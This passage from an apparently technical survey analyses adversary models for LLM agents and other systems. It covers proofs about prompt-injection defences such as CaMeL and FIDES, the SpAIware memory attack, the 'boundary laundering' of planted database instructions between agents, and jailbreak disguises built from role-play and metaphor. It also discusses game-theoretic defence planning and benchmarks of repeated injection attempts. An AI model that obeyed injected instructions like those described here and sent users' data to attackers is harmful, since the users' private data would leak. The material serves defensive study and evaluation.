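3. If the model later obeys an injected instruction, the monitor refuses the call and the attacker sees nothing. The reference agent simply waits for one step.
4. Every other step belongs to the plan, and the monitor makes the same decision about it in both agents.

Every run of the agent therefore matches a run of the reference agent in which the attacker sends the same text and sees the same messages. This also proves the stricter, uniform version.

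The theorem assumes that each injected instruction causes a single tool call and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The definition compares only runs in which equally many messages reach the attacker between reads, so it can miss a leak in which a secret affects only the number of messages. The theorem also requires the times at which the model obeys to be fixed in advance, so it does not cover a model that looks at a secret and then decides whether to obey. This gap matters because an attacker can easily write "do this only if the account number starts with 4", although the fence would presumably refuse the resulting calls as well.

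The software around the model must also meet seven conditions:

- A trusted program carries out the plan, and the model cannot change it.
- Every tool call goes through the monitor.
- Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- The attacker can't see refusals.
- The attacker can't see the agent's internal steps. Even showing the user a summary breaks this condition if the summary loads an image from the attacker's server.
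- A new session clears everything that the model has kept from untrusted text.
- The attacker can't write to trusted sources. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers is not a trusted source.

PlanTERS does not cover agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because they have no fixed plan for the reference agent to follow. It also covers only leaks, so an injection that deletes the whole mailbox without revealing anything to the attacker would not violate relative security.

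A fence makes the agent much less useful because it also blocks the plan's own calls to the revoked tools. The email agent could read a message and show its user a summary, but it could not send a reply. Relative security does not measure this loss, since the reference agent has the same fence. Dongol notes that a monitor is relatively secure if it refuses every call.

### Which small agents leak?

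Dongol checked the theory in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every step of a proof, and applied it to 25 small agents. The whole development takes about 31,600 lines. AI models helped to write the proofs, which matters little because Isabelle checks them, but people still have to make sure that the definitions mean what they should. Here are some of the verdicts:

| Agent | Protection | Verdict |
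|---|---|---|
| Summarises an email, with private data in memory | None | Leaks |
| The same | Revokes web access on reading the email | Secure |
| Reads an email and a secret | Blocks sending after the email arrives | Leaks |
| The same | Blocks sending before the email arrives | Secure |
| Reads an email, then replies | One message per run | Leaks |
| Sends its user's calendar, then reads an email | One message per run | Secure against injected messages |
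| Sends replies that the user approves | The user approves sending, but not a particular text | Leaks |
| The same | The user approves the exact text | Secure, unless the attacker sees the timing |
| A model without tools drafts a reply from an email and private notes | None | Leaks |
| The same | Labels on private data | Secure, but the honest reply is also blocked |
| Sends "1" or "0" depending on that model's answer | Labels on private data | Leaks |

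Several of these results depend on the order in which the agent acts. If the agent can send only one message, an attacker can use that message only if the agent follows the injected instruction before it sends the planned message. Approving the next message without also approving its text has the same weakness.

In the last row, the labels track data but not decisions. Both "1" and "0" are public values, so they pass the check, but the attacker can make the reading model choose between them based on the private notes. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels decisions and is meant to prevent this. Dongol did not model that mode.

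Dongol also found that removing a tool can make a secure agent insecure. If the plan sends the attacker a secret on purpose, an injection that reveals the same secret by another route gives the attacker nothing new. Once the monitor blocks the intended message, the same injection reveals a secret the attacker would not otherwise have received.

The modelled attacks include some that researchers have demonstrated on real products. In one, SpAIware, a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, the instruction made ChatGPT load images whose addresses contained the user's messages. A fence that restores the agent's tools at the start of every session does not stop this attack if it treats the memory as trusted. The agent is relatively secure if the fence counts loading the memory as an untrusted read and the model doesn't go on obeying injected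 instructions forever.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published an informal rule of the same kind in October 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these abilities:

- to process untrustworthy input
- to reach sensitive systems or private data
- to change things or communicate with the outside world

An agent that needs all three, as the email agent does, should not act without supervision, for example by a person who approves its actions.

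Meta's rule matches Dongol's simplest example, in which a summariser with private data in its memory is secure if it can only read the inbox or only fetch web pages, but leaks if it can do both. However, the rule doesn't depend on the order in which an agent uses its abilities. The agent that sends its user's calendar before reading an email has all three abilities in one session, so it requires supervision under the rule, even though Dongol proves that no injected message can make it leak.

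In other cases the rule is too permissive. It allows an agent to read untrusted mail and private data if the agent can't communicate with outsiders, but such an agent may leak data just by showing its user an image. It also allows an agent with no private data to read strangers' web pages and post messages unsupervised, so a stranger could make it post spam. Still, a team can apply the rule to agents with no fixed plan, which Dongol's theorem does not cover. His verdicts on approval help teams that follow the rule, because they show that a supervisor should approve the exact message and not just the act of sending one.

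### When agents instruct each other

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them runs CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent gives orders to a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarising all job applicants. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to also send the data to an outside email address.

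The first two agents behaved correctly, since their planners never saw the planted text. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its order to the notification agent, after the words "Send this summary to Julie via Slack". The notification agent treats its orders as trusted, so its planner read the attacker's instruction in the summary as part of the order and added a step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

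They also prove that the problem is general. If a system has agents that give orders to other agents, at least one tool that returns untrusted data, and agents that can pass one tool's results to another tool, then at least one request will lead to untrusted data ending up in an order.

Multi-CaMeL splits each order into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving planner reads the instruction, which must not depend on the output of any tool. The variables carry everything else, and the planner can use them but not read them. The interpreter enforces the split and keeps the labels attached as values pass between agents. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of a plan the system follows, but it can't add a branch.

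The researchers tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using five models and 949 attacked tasks per model. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past CaMeL used boundary laundering. The researchers turned off all rules about what data a tool call may contain, so the results concern only the choice of actions.

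### The price in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. These are the shares of tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Labels and checks, without variables | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
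| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

The middle row is closest to Dongol's fence, which he describes as FIDES's rule for actions with one label for the whole context. Hiding untrusted text in variables recovers some of the lost tasks, but FIDES still completes far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent.

In return, no attack succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the unprotected agent and 21 against FIDES with its checks off. The zero is weak evidence by itself, because the attacks were a fixed list. The researchers also used that list to set the labels, marking a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A designer labelling a real mailbox has no such list, and a field wrongly marked as trusted would give an attacker a way in. The argument about labels is a better reason to trust FIDES, because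 it doesn't depend on the wording of an attack.

These defences reduce task success less when the agents use better models. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points over five models, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drops were 13.4 points and another 0.85.

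Without any protection, GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attacks in MultiAgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from these figures that CaMeL makes the model complete fewer tasks without improving its security, because the attacks are fixed and stronger adaptive ones have had some success against every leading model tested.

Better models will not recover all of the lost tasks. Some are lost because the planner confuses variables or opens one unnecessarily, and a more capable planner makes fewer of these mistakes. But many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as making a payment. FIDES is meant to refuse the payment if anyone could have written the file. For the payment to go through, the user has to vouch for the file or approve the payment.

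## Should the adversary be assumed to do its worst, or only what pays?

The guarantees described so far cover every attacker within the model, including one who does as much harm as possible without gaining anything. Such guarantees can stop a system from completing some of its tasks, as happened with FIDES. Real attackers usually want something and have to spend resources to get it, so a designer may hope to save effort by defending only against attacks that would be worthwhile for an attacker.

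Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can show how much a designer saves by assuming the adversary does only what pays, and how much is lost if the designer has misjudged the adversary. Zhu, Rass and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity*, recommend it for robots because perfect security is usually impossible or too expensive, and a game-theoretic model helps the defender make the best use of limited resources.

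### Two depots and one guard

Suppose the drone delivery company has a large depot worth 10 and a small one worth 4. It has one guard, who can be at only one depot each night. An attacker chooses one depot, gets nothing if the guard is there, and otherwise takes everything there.

If the guard is always at the large depot, the attacker can empty the small one and the company loses 4. Choosing at random is better. If the guard is at the large depot with probability $p$, the company's expected loss is $10(1-p)$ when the attacker chooses the large depot and $4p$ when the attacker chooses the small one. A company that assumes the worst makes the larger of these as small as possible:

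$$\min_p \max\{10(1-p),\; 4p\}.$$

Raising $p$ lowers one loss and raises the other, so the best $p$ makes them equal. This gives $p = 10/14$ and an expected loss of $40/14 \approx 2.86$. Game theorists call this the minimax solution. The attacker can know $p$ as long as tonight's choice stays secret, just as a cipher's design can be public as long as the key stays secret.

The expected loss is 2.86 whatever the attacker wants, whether it hates the company, is looking for one parcel in the small depot or picks a target by tossing a coin. But the calculation depends on what the depots are worth to the company. If the small one is really worth 6, the expected loss from an attack on it is $6 \times 10/14 \approx 4.29$.

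The bound is also an average and is very different from a security claim with a small ε. An attack on the small depot succeeds 71% of the time. With one guard for two depots, no plan can keep an attacker's chance of success below 50%.

### What is it worth to know the motive?

A company that believes the attacker wants only the large depot will always guard it. It loses nothing if it is right and 4 if it is wrong. Compared with the minimax plan, it either saves 2.86 or loses an extra 1.14.

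This has the lower expected loss unless the chance of being wrong is above 71%. But that chance is a guess about who will attack, and a security claim has to hold for every attacker in the model. Also, an attacker who notices that the guard never leaves the large depot has a reason to switch targets.

Stackelberg games model this reaction. The defender commits to a plan, and the attacker observes it and picks the target that benefits the attacker most. If the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses (a zero-sum game), the defender's best plan is the minimax one. Otherwise, the defender can exploit the difference between the attacker's gains and its own losses.

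Suppose the attacker is a thief to whom the small depot is worth a fraction $v$ of the large one. The thief prefers the large depot as long as $1-p > vp$, so the company can guard it more often than under the minimax plan without driving the thief to the small one:

| Guard at large depot | Loss if thief attacks large depot | Loss if thief attacks small depot | Thief attacks large depot if $v$ is below |
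|---|---|---|---|
| 71% (minimax) | 2.86 | 2.86 | 40% |
| 80% | 2.00 | 3.20 | 25% |
| 90% | 1.00 | 3.60 | 11% |
| Always | 0 | 4.00 | No value is low enough |

If the company estimates $v$ at 10%, it can guard the large depot 90% of the time and expect to lose 1. But if $v$ is really 12%, the thief attacks the small depot and the expected loss is 3.60, which is worse than minimax. The 80% plan saves less but tolerates a much larger error.

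Researchers have dealt with such errors by assuming an interval of possible payoffs instead of a single estimate, according to the review of earlier work in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026). A company that is sure only that $v$ is at most 20% can use the 80% plan and claim an expected loss of at most 2. The claim then fails if this assumption about the adversary's motives is wrong.

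Knowing the attacker's costs can help without this risk. Suppose the thief values the depots as the company does, and each attempt costs the thief 3 in equipment and risk of arrest. Under the minimax plan, the thief's expected takings are 2.86 at either depot, which is less than the cost of an attempt, so the thief does better by not attacking. If the company has overestimated that cost and the thief attacks, the company's expected loss is still only 2.86.

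Stackelberg plans have a long practical history. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program that solves a Stackelberg game to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) lists later systems for air marshals, the US Coast Guard and wildlife patrols.

### What if the attacker has no preference?

Most of this work assumes that an attacker with several equally good targets picks the one that hurts the defender least. If $v$ is 10%, the company's best plan under this assumption is to guard the large depot 10/11 of the time, which makes the thief's gain the same at either depot. The company loses 0.91 if the thief chooses the large depot and 3.64 if the thief chooses the small one.

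Bulinski and colleagues prove that this situation is typical. If the defender's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, with probability one the best plan either involves no randomness or leaves the attacker with an equally good option that hurts the defender more. Zero-sum games are an exception, because an attacker who gains equally from two targets also does equal harm. In other games the defender can avoid the tie, for example by guarding the large depot 90% of the time, but a plan close to the tie leaves little room for error in $v$.

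*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a simulated network of 16 machines, where the defender places decoys. Several machines were identical, which makes ties likely. In one version, the standard plan had an expected loss of 63.1 if attackers broke ties in the defender's favor, but lost about 80 against attackers who split their attacks among the tied machines.

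One recommendation is to plan for an attacker who makes mistakes and picks target $j$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda U_j}$. Here $U_j$ is what the attacker expects to gain from the target, and a larger $\lambda$ means fewer mistakes. This plan beat the standard one in all 144 comparisons, even when the defender had the wrong $\lambda$. But in another version of the network, its advantage was at most 0.49 on a loss of about 77, and the standard plan did slightly better against attackers who nearly always chose their best target.

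These comparisons vary how carefully the attacker chooses, but the defender always knows what each machine is worth to the attacker, so they are not evidence that the plan would work if the estimate of $v$ were wrong. The best plan can also depend on the attacker's attitude to risk. In Sinha's experiment with data from Lobéké National Park, more risk-averse poachers spread their attacks over more places, which changed the best patrol plan.

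### Robots that can't see their attacker

The operator of a robot may not know what an attacker has already taken over. Ahmadi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2020), in *Partially Observable Games for Secure Autonomy*, add this kind of hidden information to a worst-case model. They divide an autonomous system into a computing part and a physical part, and distinguish four kinds of attack:

- **Cyber:** the attacker targets the computing part, for example by flooding its network.
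- **Physical:** the attacker damages the machine itself.
- **Cyber-physical:** the attacker uses a software flaw to make the machine do something harmful.
- **Physical-cyber:** the attacker interferes with a sensor so that the software makes bad decisions, as in spoofing the drone's satellite receiver.

They concentrate on cyber-physical and physical-cyber attacks, because existing defences for one part alone generally don't stop them.

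Their game moves between states, which describe the positions of the robots and obstacles and the situation of the attacker. Neither side sees the state. Each gets an observation that may be the same for several states, and must act in the same way after any two histories that look the same. Finding the best strategy may require unlimited memory, and no algorithm can do it for every such game. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore give each side a fixed number of memory states and look for

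$$\max_{\sigma_D}\; \min_{\sigma_A}\; \Pr(\varphi),$$

where $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_A$ are the strategies of the defender and attacker, and $\varphi$ is the mission, such as reaching a target without hitting an obstacle. This is minimax with a probability of success instead of a loss. The limit on memory is part of the attacker's budget, like the limits on computing time in cryptography, so a guarantee would not cover an attacker who remembers more.

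They plan to solve the game approximately, using heuristics. This is safe for the defender's strategy, which only has to be good enough. But if the heuristics miss the attacker's best strategy, the calculated probability of success will be too high.

The paper's example is a planned experiment with no results. A four-legged robot looks for a target, a robot called Flipper maps the obstacles, and a Segway then fetches the target. At each step the attacker can disable one of the two scouts, which stops it from moving and makes its observation useless for planning. The paper sets no limit on how often the attacker may do this. An attacker who could disable Flipper at every step would keep it from ever exploring, and a better strategy for the robots might not help. The example shows how to write a mission as a game, but it would need a limit on attacks for the solution to be of much use.

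### How exploitable is a computed defence?

For a large computer network, the defender must estimate the payoffs by running a simulator many times for each pair of strategies. In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) study the effect of errors in these estimates. They compute an approximate Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither side can improve much by changing only its own. A pair's exploitability is the most that either side could gain by such a change. If the guard and the attacker both always go to the large depot, the attacker could gain 4 by switching, so the exploitability is 4.

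According to an older theorem, if no estimated payoff is wrong by more than $\tau$, the exploitability is at most $2\tau$. Lanier and colleagues count an error only as far as the other side uses the strategy concerned. Let $q_j$ be the probability that the attacker uses strategy $j$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the error in the defender's payoff when the defender uses strategy $i$. Then

$$\tau_D = \max_i \sum_j q_j\,|\Delta_{ij}|,$$

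and $\tau_A$ is the same for the attacker. The exploitability is at most $2\max(\tau_D, \tau_A)$, plus any error made in solving the estimated game.

Suppose the depot game is zero-sum and the company thinks the small depot is worth 4 when it is worth 6. The only error is 2, so the older bound is 4. In the computed equilibrium, the attacker goes to the small depot 10/14 of the time, so the new bound is 2.86. The true exploitability is about 1.02. In 240 test runs on synthetic games, the new bound averaged about half the older one, and a sharper version that also uses the direction of each error averaged a quarter.

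These bounds hold under a wrong payoff estimate only if someone can bound the error. For practical use, Lanier and colleagues offer a certificate that doesn't require the true payoffs. It assumes the highest possible payoff for anything not yet simulated and allows for random variation between runs, but otherwise it assumes the simulator is correct. If the simulator consistently gives the small depot an incorrect value of 4, extra runs only make the company more confident in that value.

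The certificate also covers only the strategies the defender has included in the game. Outside zero-sum games, low exploitability does not limit the damage. In the equilibrium for the thief with $v = 10\%$, the guard is at the large depot 10/11 of the time and the thief goes to the small one 10/14 of the time. The exploitability is zero and the company expects to lose 2.86. The thief can switch to attacking only the small depot without lowering its own expected payoff, and the company's expected loss then rises to 3.64.

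This matters for one of the paper's test games, in which an attacker uses prompt injection against a network of language-model agents and the defender audits, resets or isolates them. The game is not zero-sum, so a defence with low exploitability could still allow much more damage than the defender expects.

### Attackers who combine skills

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers jailbreaks in which attackers disguise their requests using skills such as metaphor or role-play. The defender divides a total effort $c$ among pairs, each made up of a goal and a combination of skills. An effort of 1 blocks a pair completely. For each goal, the attacker knows which combination has the weakest defence and uses it.

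In the simplest version, effort spent on one combination doesn't help against any other. If there are $N$ combinations and goal $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of requests, attacks succeed with probability

$$1 - \frac{c}{N}\max_i p_i.$$

The defender has to cover all $N$ combinations for a goal equally, because the attacker would find any gap. The defender therefore does best by putting all its resources into the most common goal. Suppose that goal makes up half of all requests and $c$ is 10. With ten skills used one at a time, attacks succeed 50% of the time. Using the skills in pairs gives 45 combinations and raises the success rate to 89%, while using them in threes gives 120 combinations and raises it to 96%.

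The model assumes a worst-case disguise, but it relies on an estimate of what attackers want. If the goal the defender protects accounts for only 10% of requests, single-skill attacks succeed 90% of the time. With four goals, a defender could instead divide the effort equally among them, and attacks would then succeed 75% of the time, however common each goal was.

Wu and colleagues prove that an estimate of the overall risk is safe if it doesn't understate how often the adversary pursues any given goal. But if the estimated frequencies add up to 100%, at least one is too low unless they are all exactly right. To meet this condition without exact estimates, the defender has to use frequencies that add up to more than 100%.

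The assumption that defences don't carry over is pessimistic, and a complicated disguise can also make the answer less useful. In tests on GPT-3.5, an old model, 45% of attempts got a useful answer past the filters when the attacker could choose from ten single skills, and only 50% did with pairs of skills.

The paper proposes misleading the attacker. The defender lets some disguised requests appear to succeed, gives useless answers to them, and concentrates its effort on this false weak point. In the example with four goals and $c = 10$, no attack would succeed. But the proof assumes that the attacker is deceived. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the attacker knows about the defence, and such an attacker would try the combinations that the defender has left unprotected.

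## Where do the numbers in an adversary model come from?

The delivery drone's adversary model allows two corrupted sensors and the email agent's allows 1,000 messages, but both figures are only illustrations. The proof about the median of five sensors shows what happens if attackers corrupt at most two, but it gives no reason to believe that real attackers can't corrupt three.

Failure rates don't help here because they describe accidents, as Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018) also argue in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*. Security standards therefore mostly rate attacks by how much effort they take, not how likely they are. The software company itemis explains this with the sentence "Attackers don't roll dice" in its glossary page *Attack Feasibility*.

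### Points for effort

The most detailed of the common scales belongs to the Common Criteria, an international standard that laboratories use to evaluate the security of products such as smart cards. In Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the handbook for these evaluations, an attack gets points for five things that the attacker needs:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find, develop and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, rising to 19 for more than six |
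| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several bespoke kinds |

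The total score is the attack potential an attacker needs. Up to 9 points is Basic, 10–13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14–19 is Moderate, 20–24 is High, and anything above that is Beyond High. If a manufacturer claims a product resists attackers with Moderate potential, a single working attack scoring below 20 points refutes the claim.

Common Criteria (2022) is the first major revision of the standard since 2017, and Common Criteria (2025) adds corrections. According to atsec (2024), a testing company, most new evaluations have had to use the new edition since July 2024, and the last exception allowing new evaluations under the previous edition ends on 31 December 2026.

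The handbook's worked example is an access code of four to six digits. The evaluator assumes the worst case, in which the user picks four digits. All the digits must differ, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 codes, and the system also rejects 14 sequences such as 1234. An attacker can try five codes every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking the terminal. Finding the right code takes 2,513 attempts on average, or about 42 hours.

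These 42 hours are calculated from the design, much like the time to guess a cryptographic key. The rest of the rating is the evaluator's judgement that a layman with standard equipment could carry out the attack, given easy access to a terminal. Common Criteria gives this attack 1 point in total, although its own table gives 1 point each for a few days' work and easy access. It also describes 1 point as below Basic, although the table starts Basic at 0. Neither error matters for such a weak code, but two laboratories could easily differ by more than this on a harder case.

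### Rating an attack on the drone

Suppose somebody waits near the drone's route with a radio transmitter, takes over its satellite receiver with fake signals, and then shifts the reported position sideways. Here is one possible rating:

| Factor | Rating | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month | 4 | The attacker has to get the transmitter working and practise taking over a receiver without a sudden jump |
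| Expertise | Proficient | 3 | The format of civilian satellite signals is public, so the attacker needs to understand it but not discover it |
| Knowledge | Public | 0 | The adversary model already assumes that the attacker knows everything about the drone |
| Opportunity | Moderate | 4 | The attacker must be near passing drones on several days |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | The attacker needs a programmable transmitter and something to track a moving drone |
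| Total | Moderate | 15 | |

Knowledge gets 0 points, as it must for any product whose security claim covers attackers who know everything, however hard the design documents are to get. An attack that requires closely guarded documents can earn up to 11 points, so a manufacturer could otherwise improve a product's rating by keeping the design secret. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, security must not depend on that secrecy.

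The other points in the table are all estimates. A more pessimistic evaluator might say the attack needs two weeks, easy access and standard equipment, for a total of 6 points, which is Basic. A more optimistic one might say it would take an expert two months, for a total of 21, which is High. The manufacturer could narrow this range by hiring somebody to try the attack. Under Common Criteria, evaluators may estimate what an attack needs without carrying it out in full, as they often do, but they should record their reasons.

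The point values are also a convention. A second month of work adds 3 points, the same as the difference between a layman and a proficient person, and no theory explains why the two should be equal. Common Criteria states that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adjusts them for one class of hardware.

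### From 15 points to two sensors

A proof about the median needs a number of corrupted sensors, not a figure of 15 points. To get that number, the manufacturer can choose the strongest attacker the drone should resist, then rate the easiest way to corrupt one sensor, two sensors and so on until the attack is too hard for that attacker.

Suppose the drone's other four position sensors are a receiver for radio beacons on the ground, a camera, a laser scanner and a radar. An expert in radio navigation could attack both receivers with similar equipment, but would need longer to prepare. Attacking the camera as well takes skills from a different field and a separate set of specialised equipment, which Common Criteria counts as bespoke.

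| Factor | Satellite receiver | Both receivers | Both receivers and the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Expertise | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 15 (Moderate) | 21 (High) | 29 (Beyond High) |

If these ratings are right, and no other three sensors are easier to corrupt, an attacker with High potential can corrupt two sensors but not three. The drone's adversary model therefore gives the attacker a budget of two of the five sensors, which it can set to any values for the whole flight. An attacker in one spot on the ground probably couldn't control the values that freely or for that long, but a proof that holds against a stronger attacker also holds against this one.

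A test team can use the ratings more directly. To check the middle column, the manufacturer could give an expert two months, the design documents, two transmitters and access to passing drones. If the expert corrupts both receivers in a week, the rating was too high, and the manufacturer should reassess the three-sensor attack too.

The manufacturer also has to consider attacks that compromise several sensors at once. If an attacker could take over the server that sends software updates to the drones, in an attack rated at 18 points, they could falsify all five readings. The budget of two sensors would then be wrong even if every number in the table were right. Common Criteria similarly warns that weaknesses which each look hard to exploit may be easier in combination, because exploiting one can make another easier to exploit.

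### Cars, factories and AI developers

Car makers use a similar scale from ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for the electronics in road vehicles (ISO/SAE, 2021). *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that engineers rate the feasibility of each attack as high, medium, low or very low, with "high" for attacks that take little effort. They can get the rating from the same five factors. itemis describes two alternatives, one based on a common scoring system for known software flaws and the other only on how close the attacker has to get to the car. The standard lets engineers choose the method, although different methods can give the same attack different ratings.

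ISO/SAE 21434 also adds up the efforts when an attack requires several steps, but uses the rating of the easiest route if any one of several would work. The drone's rating would therefore be the update server's 18 points, however hard its sensors were to attack.

IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, describes attackers in words rather than numbers. Security level 1 is for casual or accidental violations. Level 2 is for deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation. Level 3 is for attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of control systems and moderate motivation, and level 4 is for those with extended resources and high motivation. A factory owner can use the levels to choose a list of controls, but a proof can't use "moderate resources" as a numerical limit on an attacker's resources.

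The levels include motivation, which the Common Criteria leave out of their points. The Common Criteria explain that an attacker's motivation is hard to convert into a probability of attack, except in extreme cases. They also note that the value of a target is subjective. The drone company had the same difficulty when it guessed what its depots were worth to a thief.

For companies that develop AI models, the best-known scale comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published it in 2024 in a report on preventing the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Their five "operational capacities" describe the effort behind a single operation:

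| Category | People | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One capable person | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4, ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million |
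| OC5, their top-priority operations | 1,000 leading specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The higher categories also have infrastructure from earlier operations, and the top two can use state powers such as legal cover.

This is much closer to a budget than IEC 62443's levels, since a company can at least estimate what ten professionals could do in several months, but the estimate still comes from judgement. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reuse the five categories for attackers who want a company's research ideas. They listed 44 ways of stealing such ideas and asked experts how feasible each was. The experts rated attacks through people, and attacks that exploit weaknesses in the company's own staffing and procedures, as highly feasible for every category of attacker. For example, a researcher may give an idea away in a casual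 conversation, which even an attacker with a small budget could hear.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match each category of attacker to a level of protection, but they leave each company to decide which attackers it needs to resist. A company can choose different levels for different assets. For example, it might protect its weights against OC4 and its research ideas only against OC2.

### How much do repeated attempts help?

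The email agent's budget of 1,000 messages is only useful if the designer also knows something about the chance that a message works. As in the earlier calculation for this agent, $n$ independent attempts that each work with probability $p$ succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each message independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 messages and above 99.99% in 1,000. To keep that chance below 1% in 1,000 messages, the success rate per message would have to be about 1 in 100,000. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this takes about 300,000 tests without a failure, and the result only applies to messages from the same source as the test messages.

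If the attempts aren't independent, the formula gives a probability that is too high or too low. Suppose an attack works only on the 1% of users who have changed some setting. Then 100 copies of the attack sent to one random user succeed with probability 1%, because either they all work or none does. Now suppose a lock has 100 possible codes. Each guess has a 1% chance of being right, but a burglar who never repeats a guess is certain to get in by the hundredth.

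A designer who doesn't know how the attempts are related can use a simpler bound. If no attempt has a probability of success above $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is at most $np$, whether or not the attempts are independent. The limit $p$ must also hold for attempts that an attacker makes after learning from earlier ones, so a success rate for first attempts isn't enough to establish it.

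Anthropic published figures of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They come from a benchmark of strong prompt injections by Gray Swan, a security company:

| Attempts | Attack success rate | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The prediction is roughly right for ten attempts and far too high for 100. Some test cases were probably easy to break within a few attempts, while others resisted nearly every attempt. The average is therefore a poor guide to the security of a particular email agent. An agent like the easy cases is much less secure than 4.7% implies, and one like the hard cases may be more secure.

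### A benchmark with one attempt per task

Two benchmarks from 2026 treat the attacker's budget in opposite ways. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, fix it at the start. They test three kinds of attack:

- a document tells the model to print a marker
- a search result contains another customer's secret, with an instruction to reveal it
- the output of a tool asks for an action that the user's policy forbids

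Each kind has eight tasks, and the attacker may make one fixed insertion per task. Alpay and Alpay ran every task with and without the attack, on two small models and with six levels of defence, for a total of 576 runs. The attack succeeds if a particular string appears in the model's reply.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 48 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Markers around untrusted text | 21 |
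| Removing other customers' secrets | 16 |
| Removing forbidden actions | 3 |
| Filtering suspicious lines | 2 |
| All of these together | 0 |

Every defence faces the same attacks, so the comparison is fair. The markers around untrusted text did more harm than good overall. With the markers, requests for forbidden actions succeeded in 11 of 16 runs instead of 15, but the models revealed the other customer's secret in 9 runs instead of 3.

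The zero in the last row is probably due to the defence rather than luck. Alpay and Alpay checked whether the forbidden string was still in the text that reached the model, and the combined defence had removed it every time. A model can hardly repeat a random string it hasn't seen, so further attempts wouldn't help the attacker as long as the defence always removes the string. But an attacker might encode the string so that the defence doesn't recognise it, and the benchmark excludes both encoded attacks and attackers who adapt over several turns.

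The formula for independent attempts also can't be used to extend these results to more attempts. The two models always chose the most likely next word, so sending the same text 100 times would have produced the same reply each time. An attacker who sends 100 different texts might do much better, but the benchmark did not test this.

### A benchmark that counts the rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) makes the number of attempts part of the measurement. The attacker is a language model that gets up to 15 rounds against another model. It receives its earlier attempts, the replies, and feedback on whether each attempt worked, while the defending model has no memory of earlier rounds. The 21 scenarios include an assistant that must not reveal a previous user's password and a conference reviewer who must not accept a weak paper.

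Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each attacked all three. With five contests for each pair and scenario, this makes 945 contests:

| Rounds allowed | Contests the attacker won | Prediction from the first round if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
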